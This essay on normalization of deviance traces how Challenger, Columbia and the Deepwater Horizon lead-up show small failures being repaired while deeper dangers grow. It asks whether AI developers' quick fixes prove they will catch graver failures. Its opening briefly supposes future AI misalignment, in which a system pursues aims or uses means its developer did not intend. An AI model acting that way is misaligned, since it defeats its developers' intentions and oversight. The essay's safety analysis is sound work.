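# Normalization of deviance: do quick fixes of small failures prevent disasters, and what does this mean for AI developers?

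## What is normalization of deviance, and what has it to do with fixed failures?

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standards. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term while studying the decisions that led to the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Safety researchers have since applied it to hospitals, oil rigs and railways, and lately to AI developers.

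For AI companies the idea matters because it threatens a common-sense reason for optimism, the correction argument. The argument has three premises:

1. People noticed the failures of AI systems since 2023.
2. Developers fixed those failures quickly.
3. People will notice later and graver failures too, and developers will fix them just as quickly.

The more serious failures would be cases of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developer did not intend. Anyone can check what happened after 2023, but the claim about later failures is a forecast. The record supports that forecast only if the quick repairs fixed what was actually wrong, and if more serious failures will become apparent early enough for someone to repair them.

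The objection comes from industrial disasters. Before several of the best-studied ones, people inside the organisation noticed small failures, repaired them and carried on, sometimes for years, while a deeper danger remained or grew. In 1985, an engineer on the space shuttle's booster rockets could have sincerely made the correction argument and cited successful repairs as evidence. But commercial aviation became far safer by getting people to report small failures and then fixing them. A run of repaired failures is consistent with either pattern, so to tell which one applies to AI developers, we have to look at what the repairs changed.

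### How a standard moves without anyone moving it

The process starts with an anomaly, a result that the design or rules did not lead people to expect, whether or not it does harm. For example, a new fridge might freeze the milk. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, uses "normalized" narrowly to mean that engineers, in their official analyses, took evidence that a part was not performing as predicted and "reinterpreted it as acceptable and non-deviant".

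Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, had already set out the steps. The people responsible for a part first treat an anomaly as a heightened risk. They analyse it, find a cause, fix it, and run tests to see whether the design can tolerate what happened. Once satisfied that it can, they record the risk as acceptable and recommend going ahead. They then compare the next anomaly with the analysis they have already accepted, and no longer with the original expectation, which in the shuttle's case was no damage at all.

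Suppose a lift should stop level with the floor, but its inspectors let it run as long as the gap is no more than 3 millimetres worse than the last gap they passed. They can pass a gap of 3 millimetres at the first inspection and 6 at the second. By the tenth, the gap can be 30 millimetres, and somebody trips, although no inspector ever decided that 30 millimetres was fine. If they had always measured from the floor, they would have stopped the lift once the gap exceeded 3 millimetres. In general, if each review accepts a result up to *d* worse than the last accepted one, *n* reviews can move the standard *n* × *d* away from where it began.

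Real reviews are less mechanical than that. Vaughan stresses that each decision rested on serious engineering work and looked correct at the time. The damage came in small, irregular steps, and she thinks a sudden change or a clear pattern might have shaken the engineers' confidence. It is also healthy to revise the standard somewhat, because nobody has operated a new machine before and its engineers have to adjust their expectations as results come in. The trouble begins when an organisation revises its standard without noticing, and never asks whether it would have accepted today's result at the start.

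### Mistake without misconduct

A more familiar explanation of disasters is that managers knew the danger and gambled. Vaughan borrows the term "amoral calculator" from earlier work on corporate crime for a manager who weighs the likely penalty against the likely gain and breaks the rule when the gain is larger. Some managers do act this way, and Vaughan cites the Ford Pinto, a car for which executives compared the cost of a redesign with a figure for the lives that would be lost without one.

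She expected to find the same thing at NASA, as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (winter 2025–26). But the archives convinced her that managers had followed NASA's rules, even in actions that the presidential commission considered violations, and that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct". The limited wider research she reviews points to the same conclusion. In 17 case studies of misconduct by public bodies, the criminologist Peter Grabosky found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

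The distinction matters because fines and prosecutions may deter someone who knows that an act is wrong and fears punishment, but they do little to deter a team that believes its product is safe and has test results to support that belief. Good faith doesn't protect anyone from this kind of drift either. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply this point to AI developers in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, arguing that a company can complete all its safety processes and still drift towards failure.

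Production pressure, the influence of schedule, cost or competition on decisions about safety, affects honest people too. In Vaughan's account, it acts on engineers as well as managers, before they consciously weigh the decision. For example, a driver who is late for work may decide that a new rattle under the car is probably nothing, when the same driver might have stopped to look if there had been more time.

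Outsiders often can't catch the problems that insiders in a hurry have stopped seeing, because of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Division of labour and hierarchy hide how serious a problem is, even though nobody is concealing it. Suppose three tenants on different floors report damp, one to the caretaker, one to the letting agent and one to the landlord. Each gets a fresh coat of paint, and nobody learns that a single pipe is leaking behind all three walls. More reporting doesn't always solve this. Vaughan points out that rules for circulating information widely can bury people in paper they never read, and that summaries for executives leave things out.

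### How common is it?

People came to use the term more loosely as it spread. *Reduction of Normalization of Deviation (NoD) Using a Socio-Technical Systems Approach* (Xu et al., 2024) applies it to departures from "correct or proper decisions, behaviors, or conditions" that slowly become the norm. *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm* (Acord, 2025), a US Army safety article, uses it for cutting corners. But a worker who skips a check to save time usually knows about the check, so this is closer to knowingly breaking rules than to what Vaughan found at NASA.

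The academic literature mixes the two as well. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases, found 147 papers and kept 33 that applied the idea to safety in high-risk industries. Among the cases are clinicians who disconnect a patient's monitors before the patient is fully awake, to free the operating theatre sooner, and firefighters who skip safety checks before entering a damaged building. A supervisor looking for broken rules could spot those shortcuts but would find nothing in Vaughan's case, where the engineers followed the rules in making their decision. In all these cases, people inferred that the practice must be all right because nothing bad had happened yet.

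Fourteen of the 33 papers covered healthcare, nine covered energy and process industries, and the rest covered fields such as rail, aviation and firefighting. Sedlar and colleagues found the same factors in all the main sectors, though how often each appeared varied. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Only three of the 14 discussed people growing used to risk, compared with eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries.

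Researchers in very different workplaces recognise the pattern, but nobody knows how often it occurs. The review included only papers that applied the concept, so a hospital whose standards had held for thirty years would not have appeared in it. Twenty-one of the papers relied on secondary data, one researcher did all the coding, and Sedlar and colleagues describe their model of the process as preliminary and untested. Barkett and colleagues nevertheless cite the review as consistent evidence from every sector it covered, and suggest that the dynamics belong to any organisation managing risk under competitive pressure. Thirty-three papers selected for applying the concept cannot support so broad a claim. Accident research in general has the same selection problem. In a passage reprinted in *Barry Turner*, a 2023 retrospective on a pioneer of the field, the sociologist Charles Perrow complained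 that investigations examine the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not.

### What builds up before an accident

Turner, a British sociologist, studied the years leading up to disasters well before Vaughan did. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, used public inquiries into three disasters to describe a common sequence. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match. During an incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate while people overlook or misread them. A precipitating event finally exposes the accumulated problems, and the disaster follows. For example, a household might spend years with a dead battery in the smoke alarm, boxes against the back door and a habit of leaving candles lit before a fire starts. Turner thought the last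 error was relatively unimportant in such cases, because so many problems had already accumulated.

One of Turner's reasons why people miss the build-up is the "decoy" problem, which, as *Barry Turner* explains, holds their attention and so obscures a bigger one. A team that diligently fixes problems can therefore be fixing the decoy while missing the bigger problem.

Turner's and Vaughan's findings raise problems for different parts of the correction argument. In the disasters Turner studied, people failed to notice or understand the warning signs, which casts doubt on the assumption that people will notice more serious failures in time. The engineers Vaughan describes noticed the damage, studied it and repaired it, but were still wrong about the danger.

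Sometimes the build-up is revealed by a near miss, an event that could have become an accident but didn't, because of luck or a last defence. For example, a driver looks at a phone and drifts over the centre line, but the road happens to be empty. The near miss does some good if the driver stops using the phone while driving, but makes things worse if the driver concludes that a quick glance is safe.

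The psychologist James Reason introduced the terms that most safety specialists now use for the hidden causes of failures. Latent conditions are weaknesses in design, organisation or training that go unnoticed until other events expose them. Active failures are the errors and violations of the people directly at work, which combine with those weaknesses to cause harm. AHRQ's *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, a glossary entry from the US government's healthcare quality agency, gives an example from a hospital. Someone programs an infusion pump wrongly, which is an active failure. The latent condition is that the hospital uses several types of pump, which makes such errors more likely. Buying only one type would make the error rarer across the hospital, whereas retraining the person at the pump would leave every colleague as likely to make it as before.

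### Symptom fixes and cause fixes

Retraining one person in that hospital is a symptom fix, which stops the visible failure but leaves its cause in place. Standardising the pumps is a cause fix. It removes the condition that produced the failure, so related failures also become rarer.

Outsiders will usually struggle to tell the two kinds of fix apart. Suppose a kitchen fuse keeps blowing because the old cable in the wall cannot carry the load of a kettle and a heater together. One owner fits a fuse with a higher rating. A neighbour with the same fault pays an electrician to run a heavier cable. In both kitchens the kettle boils and the fuses stop blowing. In the first, though, the cable now runs hot behind the plaster because the fuse no longer cuts the current in time.

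Fitting a bigger fuse and replacing the cable both make it nearly certain that the fuses will stop blowing, so the fact that they have stopped isn't evidence for one repair over the other. If the odds of a proper repair were even beforehand, they are still even. A very fast repair is at most a mild reason to ask whether anyone checked the wiring behind the plaster, because fixing the cause can also be quick. The bigger fuse takes five minutes and the new cable two days, but if the trouble had been a faulty kettle, the owner could have thrown it out in less time than it takes to find a fuse.

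Intermittent failures are harder still, because they can stop without any repair. A fuse that blows at random about once a month has roughly a four in five chance of lasting the next week, even if nobody repairs anything. An owner who jiggles the wires on Monday will probably believe by Sunday that the jiggling fixed the problem.

A repair can also change behaviour, as when the owner with the bigger fuse buys a second heater. Sedlar and colleagues report that people may treat a new protective measure as the solution to a known problem when it is only a backstop, and may then take liberties they would not have taken before.

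To tell the repairs apart, someone has to check more than whether the failure stopped, such as whether the sockets on that circuit are still warm and whether anybody can explain why the fuse blew. The shuttle's booster engineers had a cause and a repair for each incident, and trouble-free flights followed until a new problem appeared. Each of those flights counted as evidence for the repair and for the analysis that had called the risk acceptable. But according to Vaughan, the engineers knew only that the boosters were working, not why they worked as they did.

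## How did NASA keep repairing known faults and still lose Challenger and Columbia?

Each of the space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters was a stack of steel cases packed with fuel, and the joints between the cases had to hold in burning gas. At each joint, the rim of one case fit into a U-shaped channel on the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to seal it, and asbestos putty shielded them from the heat. At ignition, the gas was supposed to push on the putty, compressing the air between the putty and the first, or primary, ring and forcing that ring into the gap. If it failed, the secondary ring behind it was supposed to seal the joint.

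Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, traced how both moved away from that standard.

In 1977, before the shuttle first flew, engineers pumped water into a booster case until it reached about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the joint more tightly. Instead, the joint bent open by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch, enough that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal. Thiokol's engineers didn't think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable" and recommended changing the joint. He then drafted two memos,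 which his branch head signed and sent up the chain in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either memo.

In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had bent, and reclassified the joint as a part with no backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so managers signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Many of them still counted on the secondary ring. Glynn Lunney, a former shuttle programme manager who was involved in the waiver, told the Commission that he had assumed there would be two working seals most of the time.

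### From the first burn to an accepted risk

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 53 thousandths of an inch. This was the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in a field joint, a joint between the large booster segments. Marshall didn't enter it in the system that tracked flight problems, and nobody raised it at the readiness review for the third flight.

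Thiokol suspected blow holes in the putty, small tunnels that focused the hot gas into a jet. In mid-1982 the company began testing different ways of laying the putty. The putty's manufacturer had stopped making it, so NASA switched to another brand, which first flew in August 1983.

The third flight came back with no joint damage, and inspectors found no more erosion in the field joints of any recovered booster for over two years. The third flight's clean result made the damage on the second look like a one-off, but it couldn't have confirmed a repair, because nobody had tested or changed the putty before that flight.

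The next field-joint damage came on flight 41-B in February 1984. In the two months that followed, the engineers and managers went through the whole cycle that Vaughan describes, which breaks down into five steps:

1. **A sign of danger.** Inspectors found burnt primary rings in two joints, one on each booster.
2. **An official record of the raised risk.** Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall began tracking the damage.
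3. **A review of the evidence.** Thiokol calculated that a gas jet could remove at most 90 thousandths of an inch of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 95 thousandths missing still held.
4. **Acceptance.** Marshall recorded that the problem was no constraint on future launches. On 30 March, NASA's top-level review agreed to fly while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".
5. **Another flight.** Flight 41-C took off on 6 April. Inspectors later found erosion in one of its nozzle joints and signs of heat on a ring in a field joint.

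By the end of those two months, the acceptable amount of damage had gone from none to 90 thousandths of an inch. In the laboratory, a ring had survived 5 thousandths more damage than the worst predicted, a margin of less than 6 percent. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later told the Commission that there was a margin of about two and a half times. He got that figure by comparing the worst field-joint damage so far, 53 thousandths, with a later test in which a ring had sealed with 125 thousandths missing.

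The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, objected to this way of talking about margins. Officials had spoken of a "safety factor of three" because the erosion went only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail. Feynman argued that if a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor at all, because nobody designed the beam to crack. He also noted that engineers had fitted the formula behind the predictions to data on a similar material, and that some of the measurements were twice what the formula gave.

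George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, also warned Mulloy in March 1984 that the joint was more likely to fail than the similar one on the Titan rocket, and suggested that a panel study whether it needed putty at all. In April, NASA headquarters ordered a formal review of the joints. Thiokol sent a plan in May but didn't deliver its final answer until August 1985. The shuttle kept flying in the meantime.

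### A test that damaged what it was testing

One precaution probably made the erosion worse. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks. At low pressure the putty could hold the air in by itself and hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 pounds per square inch to 200. Air at the higher pressure blew through the putty, so a joint could pass only if the ring itself was sealing. But the air also left holes in the putty, and Thiokol already believed that hot gas reached the rings through such holes.

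The Commission compared flights before and after each increase in the leak-check pressure. Inspectors found damage in the field joints on one of the first nine flights, and on more than half of flights after the pressure rose to 200 psi. In the joints near the nozzle, damage rose from 12 percent of flights to 56 percent at 100 psi and 88 percent at 200 psi. A new brand of putty was introduced only a few months before the higher pressures, so the flight record can't fully separate their effects. But the engineers understood the mechanism. Mulloy answered "Yes, sir" when a member of the Commission asked whether it had been a concern that the leak check could cause the main problem.

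They kept the higher pressure because a bad ring could pass the test at lower pressure. This treated a symptom and had a side effect. Fixing the cause would have required a joint that didn't bend open and didn't rely on putty to protect the rubber.

### Cold weather and the launch constraint

Shuttle flight 51-C launched on 24 January 1985 with its booster joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Hot gas got past the primary rings in two field joints, and for the first time heat affected a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, found that the grease between the rings had turned as black as coal. Gas that leaks past a ring before it has sealed wears the rubber away much faster than a jet of gas that hits a ring already in place. Boisjoly described the process as a race between the ring sealing and the ring burning.

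Thiokol linked the leak to cold straight away. In its February presentation to Marshall, it noted that low temperature had made the leak more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. It concluded that this was "not desirable but is acceptable". Mulloy took an 18-page version to the next level of review. The version that reached the top level at headquarters was a single page and didn't mention temperature.

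Thiokol then tested how quickly a squashed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F, the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it hadn't regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes. The boosters reached full pressure in about 0.6 seconds, so even at 75°F a secondary ring that lost contact would have recovered too late.

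In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown in April, and found that the primary ring had never sealed. The ring had lost 171 thousandths of an inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum of 90. The secondary ring had held, but it had lost 32 thousandths. In response, Mulloy put a launch constraint on the shuttle.

Marshall's own definition, in a 1980 letter, said that a problem remained a launch constraint until somebody had resolved it or had good grounds to conclude that it wouldn't occur on the next flight. In practice, Mulloy explained to the Commission, launches could continue as long as the data were presented at each readiness review and the latest damage was within experience. The reasoning was that the putty in the nozzle joint had hidden a ring that could never have sealed during a leak check at 100 pounds per square inch, and that a check at 200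 would catch such rings. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that if the analysis of the nozzle joint had been wrong, people should at least have become suspicious of the analysis of the field joint.

Mulloy waived the constraint for every flight that followed. The Commission's hearing record lists six: 51-F, 51-I, 51-J, 61-A, 61-B and 61-C. Five of the six came back with heat or gas damage in at least one booster joint. The managers above Mulloy in the shuttle programme didn't know the constraint existed.

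By this time Thiokol was trying to fix the cause. In August 1985 it set up a task force and sent NASA 43 ideas for redesigning the field joint, but the task force's engineers couldn't get help from the rest of the company. Robert Ebeling, one of their managers, began a report that October with the word "HELP!" In December, Thiokol still asked Marshall to close the problem on its tracking system. Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, told the Commission he did it "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's director of engineering had wanted old items off the list. On 23 January 1986 somebody at Marshall marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error. As a result, the constraint didn't come up as an open problem in the reviews for the next flight, *Challenger*, five days later.

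### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that temperatures in Florida would fall to around 22°F overnight and reach only about 26°F by the planned launch time. They were alarmed, and arranged a telephone conference that evening with Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented their conclusion that NASA shouldn't launch until the rings were at 53°F or warmer.

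The engineers turned out to be right, but their charts didn't make a good case. According to Vaughan, they were in such a hurry that they divided the charts among themselves and faxed them without checking them together. The 53°F limit was the temperature of the coldest flight so far, and nobody could say at what temperature a ring would fail. The data also included a counterexample, flight 61-A, on which gas had leaked past the rings at 75°F. Boisjoly had inspected the parts from both flights and said the leak on the cold one was much worse, but he couldn't quantify the effect. Thiokol's material even included two laboratory tests at 30°F in which a ring had sealed, though not in a real joint.

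NASA's managers objected strongly. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 flights without it, and that NASA might have to wait until April under it. He also repeated the reasoning that had supported the earlier flights. This put Thiokol in a difficult position, because it had helped write that reasoning and a year earlier had called the cold-weather damage acceptable.

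Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend launching, and Thiokol rejoined the call to tell NASA.

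Lund later told the Commission that NASA had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly, but that night he and his colleagues, without noticing the change, had tried to prove that the booster would fail, and they couldn't. Almost no one could have proved that. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly in the hearings that five of the seals held even on *Challenger*, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

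After Thiokol read out its new position, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Vaughan points out that the line was muted during the private discussion, so people in Florida and Alabama didn't know that the engineers in Utah still objected. The engineers didn't know that people at the other sites had been expecting Thiokol to stop the launch. Others with useful information kept quiet because they thought it wasn't their place to speak.

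Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept arguing in person with the NASA managers there. He could see why they might question the figure of 53°F, but not how they could accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature the motor was supposedly qualified for. Mulloy replied that this limit referred to the fuel's average temperature, which was still 55°F. McDonald thought this was absurd, because so much fuel would stay warm for hours in almost any weather while the rings froze.

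None of this reached the officials who made the final launch decision. Mulloy considered it a booster matter that his own level had resolved. *Challenger* took off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F and broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

### What the old flights could have told them

The managers had looked at the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings, so they couldn't tell whether damage was more common in the cold. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F, which seems to show that temperature doesn't matter if the flights without damage are left out.

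With the undamaged flights included, the Commission counted field-joint damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The boosters from one warm flight sank at sea, which leaves 23 flights to compare, seven of them with damage. If temperature had nothing to do with it, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among those seven is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.004,

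or about 1 in 250. That slightly flatters the pattern, because the Commission chose where to divide warm from cold after seeing the results. The answer also depends on which joints you count. Gas or heat had damaged a nozzle joint on many of the warm flights. If you include those joints, 14 of the 23 flights had damage, and the same calculation gives about 1 in 9, which wouldn't convince many people. The field joint was the right one to worry about, though, because Thiokol had already identified it as the joint whose backup ring was least reliable. It was also the kind of joint that failed on *Challenger*.

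The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalysed the earlier flights more thoroughly in 1989 and also found strong evidence that cold made ring damage more likely. No analysis could predict precisely what would happen at 31°F, which was 22 degrees below any temperature in the record, but that uncertainty was a good reason to wait for a warmer day.

Feynman found equally large gaps between estimates of the overall risk. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. Feynman calculated that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Other solid rockets had failed far more often, in 121 of nearly 2,900 launches, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature design, and that great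 care might bring it below 1 in 100.

But the engineers didn't all agree. For the shuttle's main engines, Marshall's engineers estimated a failure rate of 1 in 300, while engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000. NASA's management again said 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer thought it was 1 or 2 in 100. The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* were too few to show which estimate was right, since a shuttle with a 1 in 100 risk of loss per flight would get through 24 flights about four times out of five.

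Feynman also found that the rules for cracks in the main engines' turbine blades had loosened in much the same way as the rules for the O-rings, so the problem wasn't limited to the boosters. But NASA could still learn from some faults while getting used to others. The engine makers studied their failures closely and fixed many of them. Of 16 serious failures, 13 came in the first half of the engines' running time and only three in the second.

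### Mistake, misconduct or power

The Rogers Commission put much of the blame on managers. It found that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself, and that Thiokol had reversed its recommendation "to accommodate a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that the managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

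Vaughan's rival explanation, that people made this mistake while following the rules, fits the years before the launch well. The damage went through one formal review after another. Even Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying within the range of past experience. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that the Commission had misunderstood the language NASA people used, and the hearings partly support this. Rogers kept taking "constraint" to mean something that ought to stop a launch, while Mulloy meant an item for the agenda.

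But Vaughan's claim that nobody broke any rules is harder to accept. The Commission found that Marshall managers hadn't reported launch constraints to the next level up, as a written NASA requirement said they must. Not everyone came to see the damage as normal, either. In July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Lund that if the nozzle joint's failure recurred in a field joint, it would be a toss-up whether that joint held, and the result could be "loss of human life". Ebeling thought that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but admitted to the Commission that he hadn't told the right people. Vaughan does acknowledge unsettled disputes among the engineers. She also found that all but one of the Thiokol engineers at the teleconference left it expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe.

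The sociologist Charles Perrow also objected that power explains more of what happened than culture does. The private half-hour at Thiokol supports him. The engineers there hadn't come to accept the risk, and Boisjoly testified that none of them spoke in favour of launching. They lost the argument because four managers could decide without them, and because NASA was Thiokol's customer. Vaughan herself later criticised the Commission for saying nothing about managers' power over engineers.

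Neither explanation is complete. Power can't explain why engineers who were free to object kept signing off on damaged rings in 1984. Their gradual acceptance of the damage explains both that and why they had so few arguments the night before launch, when, according to the official analysis, which was partly their own work, the rings had margin to spare. To prevent the next accident, NASA needed a way to compare each new anomaly with the original design and enough authority for worried engineers to stop a launch.

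### Foam

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's large external fuel tank, and from the earliest flights pieces of it broke off and hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. The designers had not planned for this, just as they had not planned for burnt O-rings. Technicians repaired the damaged heat shield after each landing, and over the years NASA came to treat foam strikes mainly as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters during a launch, and NASA kept flying while engineers investigated.

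Three months later, during *Columbia*'s launch in January 2003, a piece of foam struck the left wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused. During re-entry the damaged wing failed, *Columbia* broke apart, and all seven crew members died. A few days later, the shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam at a press conference and said he doubted that it could have caused the accident. "We were comfortable with it," he said.

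*System Effects*, a chapter Vaughan wrote after working on the staff of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, compares the two disasters and argues that the warnings before both were hard to interpret. A better flight would follow a bad one, which suggested that the repair had worked. Some incidents looked too unusual to happen again, while others happened so often that they began to look like normal operation. NASA did stop flying when a danger was obvious, as with a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but it kept flying with problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

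Division of labour also hid the danger of the foam. The office responsible for coordinating the shuttle's parts didn't cover the orbiter, although foam from the tank was a threat mainly because it could hit the orbiter. Boeing, a major contractor, had lost experienced staff in a relocation, which weakened its analysis of the strike for NASA. The board also found that deadlines had directly influenced managers' decisions about the strike. In one respect *Columbia* was worse than Vaughan's account of *Challenger*, because the board found that managers had used an informal chain of command outside NASA's rules.

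### What happened to the reforms

NASA had made many changes after 1986. It redesigned the booster joint, which was the cause fix that Leon Ray had asked for in 1977. It reviewed every problem on its list of critical parts and fixed what it could. It let engineers take part in every level of the readiness reviews, where previously they had attended only the lower ones, and an astronaut now had to sign the final approval for each launch. The managers responsible for the decision to launch *Challenger* moved to other jobs or retired early. The changes most likely to catch a new problem, however, were the ones that NASA either never carried out as the Commission had recommended or failed to keep up. Vaughan goes through them:

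| Reform | What NASA did at first | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety office at headquarters with its own money and direct authority over all safety staff | Set up the office without the direct authority | Never carried out as recommended. Each NASA center kept its own safety staff, who reported to its director and depended for money on the projects they were checking |
| More safety staff | Hired them | Undone. NASA cut the staff when its budget fell and handed more of the work to contractors |
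| Records of every anomaly, and analysis of trends | Built the databases and began the analysis | The analysis got worse as experienced people left |
| A launch rate that NASA could afford, for a shuttle that it would always treat as experimental | Promised to put safety ahead of the schedule | Undone in practice. The space station needed regular deliveries, and each safe landing made the shuttle look more routine |

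Vaughan puts much of the blame on decisions outside NASA, though people also forget the lessons of an accident over time. Congress and the White House gave NASA more money after *Challenger*, then cut its budget while expecting it to build the space station. A new administrator, Daniel Goldin, responded with the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". The Rogers Commission had devoted a chapter to schedule pressure without tracing it to the politicians who set the budget. The cuts meant that NASA's safety staff were competing for money with the flights they were supposed to check. Tight budgets don't make disaster inevitable, since air traffic control, which Vaughan also studied, stayed safe despite similar shortages.

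The reforms may also have made people too confident. Before the Columbia board published its report, many people at NASA told Vaughan that the two accidents had nothing in common because the agency had changed so much since *Challenger*. Some of them later changed their minds. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that at a NASA lunch after the report came out, a woman burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again."

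NASA's first repairs after *Columbia* didn't go smoothly either. When the board announced that it would recommend a new safety center, NASA began building one without waiting for the details. The report instead called for an independent authority over technical decisions, so NASA had to start planning a second organisation. The board had also criticised NASA for letting deadlines drive its decisions, yet when NASA invited companies in December 2003 to bid for a contract to change its culture, it gave them three weeks, later extended by ten days.

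## Why did a good safety record not prevent the Deepwater Horizon blowout?

NASA's engineers could see that the O-rings were burnt, but the managers of the Deepwater Horizon, a floating drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had excellent safety figures. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of Macondo, the well the rig had just finished drilling, and exploded. Eleven workers died, and the leak became the largest offshore oil spill in US history.

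BP was in charge of the well. It hired the rig and most of the crew from Transocean, a drilling company, and paid another contractor, Halliburton, to cement the well. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to find out what had gone wrong. Its *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) describes the final weeks before the blowout in detail.

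### Mud, cement and the negative pressure test

Oil and gas far below the seabed can be under more than 10,000 pounds per square inch of pressure. A drilling crew holds them back by filling the well with a heavy fluid called mud. If the mud is too light, oil or gas pushes into the well, which drillers call a kick. If it's too heavy, it cracks the rock and leaks away. Crews can deal with a kick if they catch it early, but gas expands as it rises. Ten barrels of gas at 5,000 feet can become more than 1,000 barrels at the surface.

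The crew also lines the hole with steel pipe and pumps cement around the bottom to seal out the oil and gas. If the cement fails, the last defence is the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that can close the well. At Macondo it sat about a mile below the rig, at the foot of a wide pipe called the riser. The blowout preventer normally stands open, so unlike the cement, it works only if somebody notices the kick and closes it in time.

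By April, BP wanted to seal the well and leave it until another rig could prepare it for production. The plan was to replace the top 8,367 feet of mud with seawater. The mud weighed about 14 pounds per gallon and seawater weighs 8.6. Each foot of fluid adds about 0.052 psi for every pound per gallon, so the change would reduce the pressure inside the well by

0.052 × (14 − 8.6) × 8,367 ≈ 2,350 psi.

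The fluid in the well would then be too light to hold back the oil and gas, and everything would depend on the cement.

A negative pressure test checks whether the cement at the bottom of a well keeps oil and gas out. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well so that oil and gas would push in through any leak, then closes the well and waits. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows out. The Macondo well passed two other pressure tests that day, but neither could check the cement at the bottom.

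### Two warnings

On 23 December 2009, the crew of another Transocean rig was replacing mud with seawater in a North Sea well. Offshore Engineer's *Macondo and the Presidential Commission* identifies the rig as the Sedco 711. The well had passed a negative pressure test, but then a valve the crew was relying on failed, gas entered the riser, and mud spewed onto the rig. The crew closed the well, but the incident led to 11 days of extra work and cost Transocean more than £5 million. Investigators from the US Chemical Safety Board later wrote that it "eerily foretold the fate of the Deepwater Horizon", according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

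Transocean studied this near miss and drew the right lesson. In March 2010 it used slides on a conference call to warn drilling supervisors that "tested barriers can fail" and that passing the test had made the crew less alert, but it invited only supervisors in the North Sea. On 5 April it put a short advisory in an online library that all its crews could use, but didn't tell them it was there. On 14 April it sent out a longer one, again only in the North Sea. The National Commission found no evidence that anybody on the Deepwater Horizon had seen either advisory. Transocean argued that this made no difference, because the advice restated good practice that the crew already knew. But the Deepwater Horizon's own rig manager told investigators that he had not known one of the main points.

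The second warning came on 8 March 2010, when the Macondo well itself kicked and the crew took about 30 minutes to realise it. The drill pipe got stuck, and BP had to cut it and drill around the blocked section. The driller, two assistant drillers and the technician who monitored the well's data that day were also working on the rig on 20 April.

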